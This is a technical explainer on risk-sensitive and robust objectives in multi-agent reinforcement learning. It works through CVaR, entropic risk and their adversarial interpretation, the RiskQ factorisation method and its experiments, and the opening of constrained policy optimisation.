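# Risk-sensitive and robust objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

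## What expected return leaves out, and two ways to put it back

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error to collect more numerical reward. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, cars at a junction or traders in a market, and their goals may coincide, conflict or partly overlap. Training usually aims to increase an agent's average total reward over many attempts. That average can be high even if one attempt in ten ends in a crash. It also depends on assumptions about the environment and the other agents, which may be wrong.

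Risk-sensitive and robust objectives both replace expected return. A risk-sensitive objective keeps the assumptions used to calculate that average but weights bad outcomes more heavily than their frequency alone would. If the designer doubts those assumptions, a robust objective has the agent maximise its expected return under the least favourable assumptions in a range. Researchers developed the two approaches independently, but they are mathematically equivalent under fairly general conditions.

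### Markov games and their equilibria

The standard model is the Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game. Shapley introduced it, and Littman later made it the framework for multi-agent learning, as reviewed in *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024). *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses a version played in episodes of H steps. At each step, every agent sees the current state, and all agents choose actions at the same time. Each agent then receives a reward that depends on the state and the joint action, which is the list of all agents' choices. The state and joint action also determine the probabilities of the next state. With a single agent, this is a Markov decision process, the usual setting of ordinary reinforcement learning. With a single state and a single step, it is a table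 of payoffs.

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action probabilities in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards that an agent or a team collects over an episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return R is a random variable because the transitions, and often the policies, are random. A risk-neutral agent maximises the expected return, E[R], and ignores everything else about the distribution of R.

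How good one agent's policy is depends on what the others do, which is why theorists look for equilibria. The example here and in most of what follows is a small invented game in which two agents each choose between attempting a joint plan and taking a safe action. An agent that attempts the joint plan gets a reward of 10 if its partner joins and −20 if the partner does not. The safe action gives a reward of 5 whatever the partner does.

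A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has three. In the first, both agents join, and each gets 10 and would get 5 by switching. In the second, both play safe, and each gets 5 and would get −20 by switching. In the third, each agent joins with probability 5/6, so joining gives the other agent an expected return of 5, the same as playing safe.

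In a Nash equilibrium, agents randomise independently of each other. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over policies, so the agents' choices can be correlated, as if through a shared random signal. No agent can gain by committing in advance to a different policy. Suppose a public coin flip decides between "both join" and "both play safe". Each agent's expected return is then 7.5. If one agent ignores the coin and always joins, its expected return falls to −5, because its partner joins only half the time. If it always plays safe, it gets 5. Neither deviation improves on 7.5, so this joint distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agents' choices are not independent.

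The looser definition makes computation much easier. Outside two-player zero-sum games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, a standard mark of intractability. Jin and colleagues proved that their algorithm, in which every agent learns separately, finds a coarse correlated equilibrium to within an error ε in about H⁵SA/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions that any one agent has. The bound therefore grows with A rather than with the number of joint actions, which is ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each. However, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding a Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, whose signal depends only on the current state, is PPAD-hard even when a single player controls the transitions. The equilibria that agents can learn efficiently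 use signals that also depend on the time step or on the history of play.

Both definitions use expected return, but another valuation can replace it. For example, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) defines a robust Nash equilibrium as one in which no agent can improve its worst-case value by changing only its own policy.

### Three ways for the joint plan to fail

If an agent's partner joins with probability 0.9, the joint plan has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. The safe action returns 5, so a risk-neutral agent chooses the plan. This is reasonable for an operator who runs the plan ten thousand times and cares only about the total, which will be near 70,000 even after about a thousand failures, compared with 50,000 for the safe action. But this reasoning assumes that later gains can make up for an early loss, that 0.9 is the right probability,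 and that the partner's behavior won't change.

Suppose that 0.9 is exactly right. The partner is a machine with a fixed program and a radio that loses one message in ten. This kind of chance in a known environment is called aleatoric uncertainty. More data will not reduce it, and the only open question is how much weight to give bad outcomes.

Now suppose the 0.9 came from a simulator or from twenty trials. The true figure might be 0.8, which would make the joint plan worth only 4. This doubt about the model is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data helps reduce it. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) separates it from chance by nesting one risk measure inside another. The inner measure scores the random outcomes under a given distribution, and the outer one scores the uncertainty about which distribution is correct. A player may be willing to take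 risks with one kind of uncertainty and cautious about the other.

The partner may also be an agent that is still learning, that trained elsewhere with other partners, or that wants the plan to fail. A common shortcut is to treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that this is exact while their policies stay fixed but false once they are learning too. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* that an algorithm must handle the environment's randomness, which is stationary, separately from the risk that comes from other agents' actions, which shifts as their strategies change. Caution about what the other agents will do is called strategic risk aversion.

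All three stories fit the same payoffs and the same 0.9. Expected return is 7 in each.

### The same choice under other objectives

A simple correction subtracts a penalty for spread, so that the agent maximises E[R] − λ Var[R] for some weight λ. This criterion has been popular in finance since Markowitz used it in 1952, according to the survey *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023). The joint plan has a variance of 81, so with λ = 0.05 it scores 2.95, less than the safe action. But variance penalises returns above the mean as much as returns below it. A lottery that pays 5 nine times in ten and 105 otherwise can never do worse than the safe action, yet its variance is 900 and its score at the same λ is −30.

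Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, looks only at the bad end. It is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. The worst 20% of the joint plan's outcomes consist of the 10% that pay −20 and another 10% that pay 10, so the CVaR is −5. A simple quantile would miss the problem altogether, since the return that marks off the worst 20% is 10. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, work with costs and therefore average the upper tail. Converted to returns, their formula is

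CVaR_α(R) = max over w of { w − (1/α) E[max(w − R, 0)] }.

Here w is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts a penalty proportional to the average shortfall below it. In the example, the best threshold is w = 10. The average shortfall is then 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the formula gives 10 − 3/0.2 = −5.

Entropic risk uses the whole distribution but weights low returns exponentially:

−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τR)].

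Howard and Matheson introduced the entropic risk measure into Markov decision processes in 1972, and the same survey calls it the most widely used risk measure in dynamic decision-making. It approaches the mean as τ approaches 0 and the worst case as τ becomes very large. For small τ, it is close to the mean minus τ/2 times the variance. The joint plan is worth about 6.05 at τ = 0.02, where the agent still attempts it, but about −0.68 at τ = 0.1.

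The effect of τ depends on the units of reward. If every payoff in the game is divided by ten and τ stays at 0.1, the joint plan is worth 0.66 against 0.5 for the safe action, so the choice switches to the joint plan even though nothing about the situation has changed. With CVaR, dividing all returns by ten also divides the CVaR by ten, so the choice stays the same.

The robust approach still uses expected return, but over a set of possible environments or behaviours, called the uncertainty set. This set usually contains everything within a given distance, the radius, of a nominal model, which is the estimated or simulated environment. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected return over the set. If the joining probability may fall by as much as ρ below 0.9, the joint plan's robust value is 7 − 30ρ. If the set contains every possible behaviour of the partner, the value is −20, the full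 worst case.

| Objective | Joint plan is worth | Agent switches to the safe action when |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 7 | never |
| Mean − λ × variance, λ = 0.05 | 2.95 | λ exceeds about 0.025 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | −5 | α is below 0.6 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 0.02 | 6.05 | τ exceeds about 0.037 |
| Entropic risk, τ = 0.1 | −0.68 | τ exceeds about 0.037 |
| Joining probability may fall by ρ = 0.1 | 4 | ρ exceeds about 0.067 |
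| Full worst case | −20 | always |

An agent can also maximize expected return under a constraint on what it may do. For example, a rule that no plan may lose points more than 5% of the time would exclude the joint plan, however large its expected return. Ghaemi and colleagues call a risk measure implicit when it enters as a constraint and explicit when it replaces the objective.

### Risk aversion as a game against an adversary

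A representation theorem from mathematical finance connects CVaR and the uncertainty set, which look like different kinds of object in the table. CVaR is a statistic of a known distribution, while the uncertainty set is a precaution against not knowing the distribution. *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) introduced convex risk measures as an extension of the earlier coherent risk measures, and extended the representation theorem for coherent measures to cover them.

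*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) states three mild conditions for returns, where higher is better. A return that is never lower must not score lower. Adding a sure amount c to the return must add c to the score. A blend of two returns must score at least as well as the same blend of their scores, a condition that becomes convexity when the sign is reversed for losses. If doubling every return also doubles the score, the measure is coherent. CVaR is coherent. Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because doubling the returns does not generally double its score, which is the units problem described earlier. The variance penalty fails the first condition, as the lottery showed.

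The theorem then says that, when there are finitely many outcomes, any such measure equals

min over q of { E_q[R] + penalty(q) },

where q runs over all probability distributions on the outcomes. One can read this as a move by an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces the nominal distribution p with some q of its own choosing, in order to make the agent's expected return as low as possible, and pays a penalty for doing so, which the agent receives. The risk-averse value under p is what remains after the adversary has done its best.

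For entropic risk, the penalty is (1/τ) KL(q, p). The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q, p) is the sum over outcomes of q log(q/p), which is zero when q equals p and grows as they become more different. The adversary minimises the formula by multiplying each outcome's probability under p by exp(−τ × return), then rescaling the results to add up to one. Substituting the resulting q back into the formula gives −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τR)].

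We can check this with the joint plan. At τ = 0.1, success gets the weight 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.331 and failure gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739, so the adversary raises the failure probability from 0.10 to about 0.69. At that probability, the plan's expected return is −10.72. The divergence is about 1.004, and the adversary's penalty is ten times that. Adding the penalty to the expected return gives −10.72 + 10.04 = −0.68, which matches the entropic value in the table.

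At τ = 0.02 the adversary's penalty for changing the odds is five times as large, so it raises the failure probability only to 0.17. The plan's expected return under those odds is 4.95, slightly worse than playing safe. The agent still attempts the plan because the objective adds the adversary's penalty of 1.10 to the expected return, for a total of 6.05.

Coherent measures correspond to an adversary who can change the outcome probabilities within fixed limits without penalty. For CVaR, no outcome's probability may rise to more than 1/α times its nominal value. With α = 0.2, the probability of failure can rise fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, which gives an expected return of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5. This is also the robust value of an uncertainty set with ρ = 0.4. The two thresholds in the table also match: averaging over the worst 60% allows the probability of failure to reach 0.167, and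 so does letting the joining probability fall by 0.067.

If the adversary faces a hard limit of 1.004 on the divergence instead of a penalty for it, the joint plan is worth −10.72 rather than −0.68. The version with a hard limit is called entropic value at risk.

### From a single draw to a whole episode

The adversary can alter more in a game with many steps, because each transition has its own probabilities. Osogami, in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, proved two equivalences for this case. An agent that minimises the expected exponential of its total cost, which is entropic risk applied to costs, behaves exactly like one that minimises expected cost against an adversary who perturbs the transition probabilities and is penalised for the divergence at each step. (Osogami's printed formula multiplies the divergence by the risk parameter where it should divide.)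 An agent that applies CVaR afresh at every step behaves like one that faces an uncertainty set at every step, within which the adversary can raise any transition probability by a factor of up to 1/α. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the connection to convex risk measures more generally.

Chow and colleagues treated the CVaR of the whole episode's cost. Their adversary also multiplies transition probabilities, but the product of the multipliers along any trajectory may not exceed 1/α, so it cannot impose the worst case at every step. Suppose the joint plan is played three times with independent draws, for a nominal expected total of 21. An adversary allowed a factor of up to five in each round lowers that total to −15, while one limited to a factor of five across all three rounds lowers it to −4.35.

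Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the best policy, which adds the remaining budget to the state. Its recursion is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, but *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a counterexample showing that it can fail when the agent uses it to choose one. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, went further, finding a decision problem in which no single policy is optimal for every initial level of risk. The equivalence between CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds for a given policy, but optimising against that adversary is harder than the 2015 paper suggested.

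### Which distribution, and how far

The two objectives can be numerically equivalent even when the reasons for using them differ. Föllmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, interpret the convexity of a risk measure as aversion to model risk, and distinguish it from classical risk aversion, which comes from the curvature of a utility function. This distinction affects how a designer should respond to new data. A designer who chose ρ = 0.1 because twenty trials are too few should reduce it after two thousand, but one who chose α = 0.2 because a failure would be unbearable has no reason to change it, however well the odds are known.

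The theorem also leaves open which distribution the adversary may change. Suppose the 10% failure rate has two parts: the equipment breaks with probability 0.01, and when it works, the partner stays away with probability 1/11. If the adversary can raise only the equipment's failure probability by a factor of five, overall failure rises to 0.136, the joint plan is worth 5.9, and the agent goes ahead. If it can instead raise only the partner's probability of staying away by the same factor, overall failure rises to 0.46, the plan is worth −3.8, and the agent stays put. The agent is equally risk-averse in both cases, by the same formula. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns the adversary into a helper for teams by letting it alter the agents' own action probabilities in their favour.

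Neither the CVaR adversary nor the entropic one can make an impossible outcome possible. The CVaR adversary can only multiply a nominal probability by a finite factor, which leaves zero at zero, and the entropic adversary's divergence is infinite if q allows something that p rules out. An agent that learned with a perfectly reliable partner has a nominal failure probability of zero, so at any α or τ above zero and short of the limiting worst case, it will value the joint plan at the full 10. With an uncertainty set of radius ρ, the joining probability can fall from 1 to 1 − ρ, so the plan is worth 10 − 30ρ and the agent abandons it once ρ passes 1/6. This may be the most important difference between the objectives for an agent that is about to meet strangers, and the duality theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

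When the distribution describes another agent's behavior, that agent may be cautious too, and their shared pessimism can bring about the outcome they fear, whereas pessimism about the weather doesn't change the weather. Suppose both agents in the game initially believe that the other joins with probability 0.9, and both use entropic risk with τ = 0.1. Both play safe, so the probability of joining is now 0 and each agent's pessimism looks justified. Each receives 5 when 10 was available.

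The designer also has to choose the size of the adversary's allowance by setting the one free parameter in either Grand-Clément's adversary with a penalty or Chow and colleagues' adversary with a budget. It also matters whether the allowance renews at every step and whether the adversary may choose separately in each state. The latter property, called rectangularity, makes robust planning tractable.

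Experiments suggest that training agents against one kind of disturbance can leave them vulnerable to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared 13 types of disturbance to the agents' observations, their actions and the environment, and measured how strongly robustness to one type correlated with robustness to another. Correlations were significantly lower across those three groups than among the subtypes within the observation and action groups. Policies trained to withstand disturbed actions remained vulnerable to disturbed observations. Agents trained against small disturbances to every agent also failed when a large one hit a single agent.

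## RiskQ: a cooperative team that optimises the bad tail of its returns

Unlike the agents in the two-agent game above, agents in a fully cooperative team all share one reward, so the designer can pick a single risk measure for the whole team. Getting the team to follow that measure without a central controller is hard, because after training each agent sees only part of the environment and must choose its own action. An objective such as "maximise the mean of the team's worst 10% of returns" therefore has to be turned into a separate rule for each agent.

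### Splitting a team's value among its agents

Cooperative teams usually learn by centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information during training but each acts on its own observations during execution. Estimating the expected return of every joint action during training scales poorly, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even with those estimates, no single agent would know enough during execution to pick the best joint action.

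Value factorisation builds the team's value from one small value function per agent. The simplest method, VDN (value-decomposition networks), adds them up:

Q_team = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Q_N.

QMIX replaces the sum with a neural network that can represent more complicated functions, constrained so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Both methods satisfy the individual-global-max principle, which means that if every agent picks the action with the highest individual value, the joint action has the highest team value. This holds for a sum because each agent controls one term and can maximise it separately.

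The individual values are not returns that any agent receives. Training adjusts them until their combination predicts the team's return.

### Why the bad tail does not split

The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but tail measures generally don't add up this way. Suppose an operator runs two delivery robots, and the team's return is the sum of their earnings. On the fast road, a robot earns 10 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, independently of the other robot. On the slow road, it always earns 3. The operator wants to maximise the team's CVaR at α = 0.1, which is the mean of the worst 10% of returns.

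A robot considering only its own earnings sees that it earns nothing in the worst 10% of outcomes on the fast road, so it takes the slow road. If both robots do this, the team gets 6. But if both take the fast road, they fail together only 1% of the time. The team's worst 10% then consists of that 1% and another 9% in which one robot fails and the other earns 10, so the team's CVaR is 9.

| Joint choice | Mean | Team's CVaR | Sum of the robots' own CVaRs |
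|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| One slow, one fast | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Both fast | 18 | 9 | 0 |

The robots are too cautious because neither accounts for the other probably making up for its failure. If a flood closed the fast road to both at once, they would fail together, and the slow road would be the right choice for the team. The agents' CVaRs and quantiles sum to the team's when their returns rise and fall together, which statisticians call comonotonicity.

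The mismatch can be much larger with quantiles. *RiskQ* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using the median, where the median of two equally likely values is taken to be the lower one. Action a pays 0.25 or 1 with equal probability, and action b pays 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each agent prefers a because its median is 0.25, while b's is 0. For two independent agents, the median of the total is 1.25 if both choose a and 100 if both choose b.

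RiskQ therefore proposes a risk-sensitive version of the principle. Let ψ be a risk measure, Z_team the distribution of the team's returns, and Z_i the return distribution for agent i. The joint action that maximises ψ(Z_team) must be the same as the one the agents produce when each maximises its own ψ(Z_i). When ψ is the mean, this becomes the ordinary principle applied to average returns.

### DFAC, RMIX and DRIMA

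An agent needs more than the average return to evaluate the tail. In distributional reinforcement learning, a network predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action, usually as a list of quantiles. For example, the worst 10% of returns fall below the quantile θ(0.1).

*DFAC Framework* (2021) brought this idea to value factorisation. It splits each distribution into its mean and its shape, meaning the deviations from the mean:

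Z = E[Z] + (Z − E[Z]).

The means combine as in VDN or QMIX, and the deviations are summed. The resulting algorithms are DDN and DMIX, and *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a third, DPLEX. The framework guarantees that the agents' choices maximise the team's mean, but this guarantee doesn't extend to other risk measures. Shen and colleagues show this with a single agent that chooses between a sure 5 and an even chance of 6 or 0. If the mixing function raises 5 to the power of the mean, the team's distribution puts the sure option at 3,125 and the gamble at no more than 128. An agent that considers only the best case would still gamble, even though the sure option has the better best case for the team.

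*RMIX* (2021) calculates each agent's CVaR from that agent's learned return distribution and feeds the results into QMIX's mixing network. The network outputs a single number, so RMIX does not represent the distribution of the team's return. As Shen and colleagues point out, its agents maximise that number instead of the team's CVaR, and the two are guaranteed to be equal only at α = 1, where CVaR is the mean.

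The third method, *DRIMA*, by Son, Kim and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative uncertainty, which arises because agents cannot communicate, from environmental uncertainty, which comes from random transitions and rewards. It has a separate risk level for each. One network uses the environmental level to estimate the joint action value. This network guides a second estimate, which is built from the individual agents' values using the cooperative level. According to Ghaemi and colleagues, DRIMA outperformed other methods in StarCraft when agents were neutral about the environment and optimistic about their teammates.

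DRIMA combines the agents' quantiles one level at a time, using a QMIX-style network. This keeps the agents' choices consistent with the team's objective if that objective is a single quantile, but it can fail for the mean or CVaR, which average over many quantiles. In Shen and colleagues' counterexample, the network adds the cubes of the agents' quantiles. Each agent prefers a sure 3 to an even chance of 5 or 0, which averages 2.5, but the team's average after cubing is 54 if both take the sure option and 125 if both gamble.

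### How RiskQ builds the team's distribution

RiskQ also works level by level, but it restricts the mixing to a weighted sum. For every quantile level ω,

θ_team(ω) = k₁θ₁(ω) + k₂θ₂(ω) + … + k_Nθ_N(ω), with every k_i ≥ 0.

An attention network, which learns how much each agent matters in the current situation, sets the weights.

The formula suits any risk measure that is a weighted average of quantiles. These are the distortion risk measures,

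ψ(Z) = ∫₀¹ g′(ω) θ(ω) dω,

where g′ sets the weight on each level. For CVaR the weight is 1/α below α and zero above it. RiskQ's default is the Wang measure with parameter 0.75, which gives the worst 10% of outcomes about 30% of the total weight and the best 10% about 2%.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

ψ(Z_team) = k₁ψ(Z₁) + k₂ψ(Z₂) + … + k_Nψ(Z_N).

Each agent again controls one term, so the agents maximise the total by each maximising their own term. The proof requires that the weights not depend on the agents' actions. The weights must also be the same at every quantile level, unless ψ is a single quantile.

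RiskQ can make tail measures add up because it sums the agents' quantiles at the same level, which treats their bad outcomes as if they always coincided. This can misrepresent the team's returns. Suppose RiskQ has learned the delivery robots' returns correctly whenever at least one takes the slow road. Its formula then forces it to predict a 10% chance of 0 and a 90% chance of 20 when both take the fast road. The predicted CVaR would be 0 instead of the true 9, so both robots would take the slow road. The risk-sensitive principle makes the agents' choices agree with the learned model of the team's returns, even if that model is inaccurate.

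Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum limits what RiskQ can represent. They tried three variants with more flexible mixing, and all performed worse on two StarCraft maps, so the restriction may not matter much there. RiskQ differs less from DFAC than the general counterexample suggests. DDN sums both means and deviations, so when it combines quantiles level by level, it uses RiskQ's formula with every weight equal to one. RiskQ adds learned weights and agents that act on the risk measure. In most of Shen and colleagues' tests, the learned weights beat a plain sum.

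Each agent's network takes in the agent's history of observations and actions and outputs 32 quantiles for every available action. The agent computes ψ from each action's quantiles and takes the action with the highest ψ, except when it occasionally explores at random.

Training requires only the team's reward. For each stored step, the algorithm finds the action each agent would choose next under ψ, then builds a target distribution from the reward plus the discounted team quantiles at the next step. The loss function is quantile regression. At level 0.1, it penalises a prediction that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. Training therefore moves the prediction towards the value that about 10% of the targets fall below.

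### Cliffs, cars and StarCraft

The first test used two grids with a cliff, one 4 by 11 squares and the other 4 by 15, on which two agents had to reach a goal together. The penalty was 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall, which also ended the episode. RiskQ reached the optimal return on both grids, ahead of RMIX and two configurations of DRIMA.

In the second test, one car had to follow another to a destination, with a risk of crashing above a speed limit. In the version where any speeding caused a crash, RiskQ used CVaR at α = 0.2 and had higher returns and fewer crashes than the other methods, including a version of DRIMA set to avoid environmental risk. RiskQ also outperformed them when the chance of a crash rose gradually with speed, but risk aversion cannot explain that result because RiskQ used α = 1 there, which is the ordinary mean.

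The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of battles in which every unit on one side is a separate agent and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Shen and colleagues tested RiskQ on three harder versions of a map with three units against five. One version prolonged random exploration during training, another penalised damage to the team, and the third had one agent act randomly half the time during testing. RiskQ had the highest win rate in all three. On the standard version of the map, it reached its best performance after 1.2 million training steps, and neither RMIX nor DRIMA matched it. But it finished second on a map with 27 units against 30.

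These experiments mostly measure average returns and win rates, which are not what a risk-averse agent maximises. Even so, RiskQ won more often with the Wang measure than with the mean. Shen and colleagues suggest that cautious units help win by staying alive longer. If so, risk aversion was a useful tactic in StarCraft, and the win rates are weak evidence of how well RiskQ protects a team from rare disasters.

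Shen and colleagues tested whether agents need to share a risk measure by switching about half the team from the Wang measure to the best case, the mean, or CVaR at α = 0.2. Performance fell with all three, except on a simple map with only two agents. A team in which every agent used the mean did reasonably well in StarCraft, which suggests that the mismatch did more damage than risk neutrality. In another test, three agents each had a different measure. Performance was poor even when the training targets used the Wang measure for everyone, so consistent targets alone were not enough. Shen and colleagues' explanation is that an agent with a pessimistic view of its teammates may flee while the others fight. A designer can give every agent in a team the same measure, but players with their own goals may have different attitudes to risk.

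### What came after RiskQ

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) extends the factorisation principle to worst-case models of the environment. *Tackling Uncertainties in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Integration of Agent Termination Dynamics* (2025) adds a safety function to a distributional method but keeps DFAC's split into mean and shape, so its guarantee of consistent choices applies to the mean.

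RiskQ's mixing formula has also been used to schedule electricity, where the results show more clearly what is given up for protection against bad outcomes. *Cooperative Energy Scheduling of Multi-Microgrids Based on Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates three small power networks that share a limited connection to the main grid. Each has solar panels, a battery and a gas turbine. If demand exceeds what the networks can generate and import, they must cut off some customers. The agents trained on 20 week-long scenarios and were tested on 20 others.

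The baseline, MAPPO, adjusts each agent's policy directly using a shared estimate of how good the current state is. The risk-sensitive version replaces that estimate with the CVaR of a team distribution built with RiskQ's formula. A third version adds a shared memory that the agents use to exchange information.

| Method | Tail used in training | Total cost for the week (yuan) | Risk of cutting off supply (CVaR, kWh) |
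|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | none | 174,817 | 687 |
| MAPPO | none | 173,537 | 471 |
| Risk-sensitive MAPPO | worst 10% | 178,235 | 69 |
| With shared memory | worst 50% | 175,953 | 163 |
| With shared memory | worst 10% | 176,677 | 73 |

Without shared memory, the risk measure cut tail risk by 85% and raised costs by 2.7%. Adding shared memory lowered the extra cost to 1.8%, with almost as large a reduction in tail risk. The cautious agents charged their batteries and ran their turbines earlier in the day, although this was not the cheapest option, to have power in reserve for the evening peak.

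Sharing observations can also help a team more than risk sensitivity does. Aydın and Ceran (2026) tested RiskQ on a task in which two groups of agents had to pass through a corridor at different times. RiskQ and QMIX scored between 0.2 and 0.6 out of a possible 2. Their method, MASK, which combines a RiskQ-style mixer with limited communication, scored 2 with four of its five agents transmitting at each step. A risk-neutral method with full communication also scored 2, so the improvement came from sharing observations. In the car-following game, however, the risk-neutral method was unstable and performed poorly, while MASK did well with only one car transmitting at a time.

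MASK lets the mixing weights vary with the quantile level. RiskQ's proof does not cover this for CVaR, the measure that MASK uses.

### The whole episode or one step at a time

The CVaR of a whole episode's return, which Chow and colleagues studied, is a static risk. A dynamic, or nested, risk applies the measure at every step to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows. Static risk is often easier to interpret, but dynamic risk has a Bellman equation (*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, 2024). Most reinforcement learning relies on this recursion to calculate a state's value from the values of the states that follow.

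Dynamic risk can be very cautious because it compounds the risk of bad outcomes at every step (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, 2023). This is why three rounds of the joint plan scored much worse under dynamic risk than under static CVaR.

Static CVaR has no simple recursion because the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already collected. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 5 with equal probability, then reaches the same state either way. There it can take a sure 4 or an even chance of 10 or 0. Its objective is to maximise the mean of the worst half of its total returns.

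| Policy | Possible totals | Mean of the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 4, 9 | 4 |
| Always gamble | 0, 5, 10, 15 | 2.5 |
| Gamble only after receiving 5 | 4, 5, 15 | 4 |
| Gamble only after receiving 0 | 0, 9, 10 | 4.5 |

The best policy gambles after bad luck and plays safe after good luck, so an agent that knows only its current state cannot follow it. A policy that optimises dynamic CVaR would take the sure 4 in both cases, because the gamble returns 0 in the worst half of its outcomes.

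State augmentation solves the problem by tracking how much more the agent needs to reach a target return. The threshold formula for CVaR turns the task into minimising the average shortfall below that target, which is 9 in this example. After receiving 5, the agent needs 4 more, which the sure option provides exactly. After receiving 0, it needs 9 more. The sure option leaves it 5 short, while the gamble leaves it 4.5 short on average. Once the state includes the amount still needed, an ordinary recursion works for any fixed target, and a separate search finds the best target.

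Bäuerle and Ott introduced this method in 2011, but their agent receives a learning signal only at the end of the episode. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, spread this signal over the steps by rewarding the agent for each reduction in the shortfall. In the example, the agent receives a reward of 5 for the initial 5 and a reward of 4 for the sure 4 that follows. They prove that the new recursion converges from any bounded starting estimate, whereas the older one can collapse to zero everywhere.

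RiskQ optimises neither static nor dynamic risk exactly. Its networks predict the distribution of the whole remaining return, so for a fixed policy an accurate prediction would give the correct static CVaR. But when the agents choose an action, they apply the risk measure only to future rewards and ignore those the team has already collected. In the example, such an agent would always take the sure 4 and miss the better policy. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that distributional methods of this kind can learn policies that are optimal for neither type of risk. Shen and colleagues combined RiskQ with Lim and Malik's corrected recursion, and the combination performed poorly. They concluded that the flaw may not matter much for performance, but in their StarCraft tests they measured performance by win rate, which does not show whether the agents achieved the best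 possible CVaR.

The microgrid scheduler has a similar gap. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues uses the risk-adjusted value only as a baseline, a number subtracted to reduce noise, and guarantees a local optimum of expected return. The caution in their results probably comes from a part of the algorithm outside the proof, where the risk-adjusted value of the next hour is used to estimate future returns.

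Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did aim for static CVaR in a team whose agents exchange value estimates with their neighbours. They added the current risk level to the state, following Chow and colleagues' recursion, so their proof of optimality shares the flaw described in that recursion.

Single-agent methods are more advanced. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) uses learned return distributions to optimise a broader family of static risk measures. Muni and colleagues tested their method on a robot crossing a small grid with craters, and a single training run produced policies for every level of risk. In a team, the return still needed depends on the whole group's rewards, which an agent acting on its own observations may not know. The agents would need to observe the team's reward or receive a running total, and RiskQ provides neither.

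## Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation: keeping reward and safety apart

The rewards in RiskQ's cliff test treated a fall as exactly as bad as a hundred extra steps, which the designer had to decide in advance. A constrained objective avoids that decision by keeping a second total, the cost, which counts only harm. The agents look for the highest expected return among the policies that keep the expected cost within a limit d:

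maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Here J_R is the expected return of the joint policy π, and J_C is its expected total cost over an episode. The cost might be 1 for each collision or for each time step above a speed limit. A Markov game with limits on such costs is called a constrained Markov game.

The limit can apply to something other than the mean cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost exceeds some level. A CVaR constraint limits the CVaR of the cost, where the worst outcomes are the highest costs. A policy with a cost of 25 in every episode has the same mean cost as one with no cost in 39 episodes out of 40 and a cost of 1,000 in the fortieth, so a limit on the mean cannot distinguish them.

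| Constraint | Steady policy | Policy with rare disasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| Cost above 25 in at most 5% of episodes | 0%, passes | 2.5%, passes |
| Mean of the worst 5% of costs at most 25 | 25, passes | 500, fails |

The chance constraint misses the disaster because it counts bad episodes without measuring how bad they are.

### Turning a limit into a price

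Most training methods replace the limit with a price on cost, the Lagrange multiplier λ. The agents maximise

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

at the current price, and after each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the agents break the limit and falls while they are under it.

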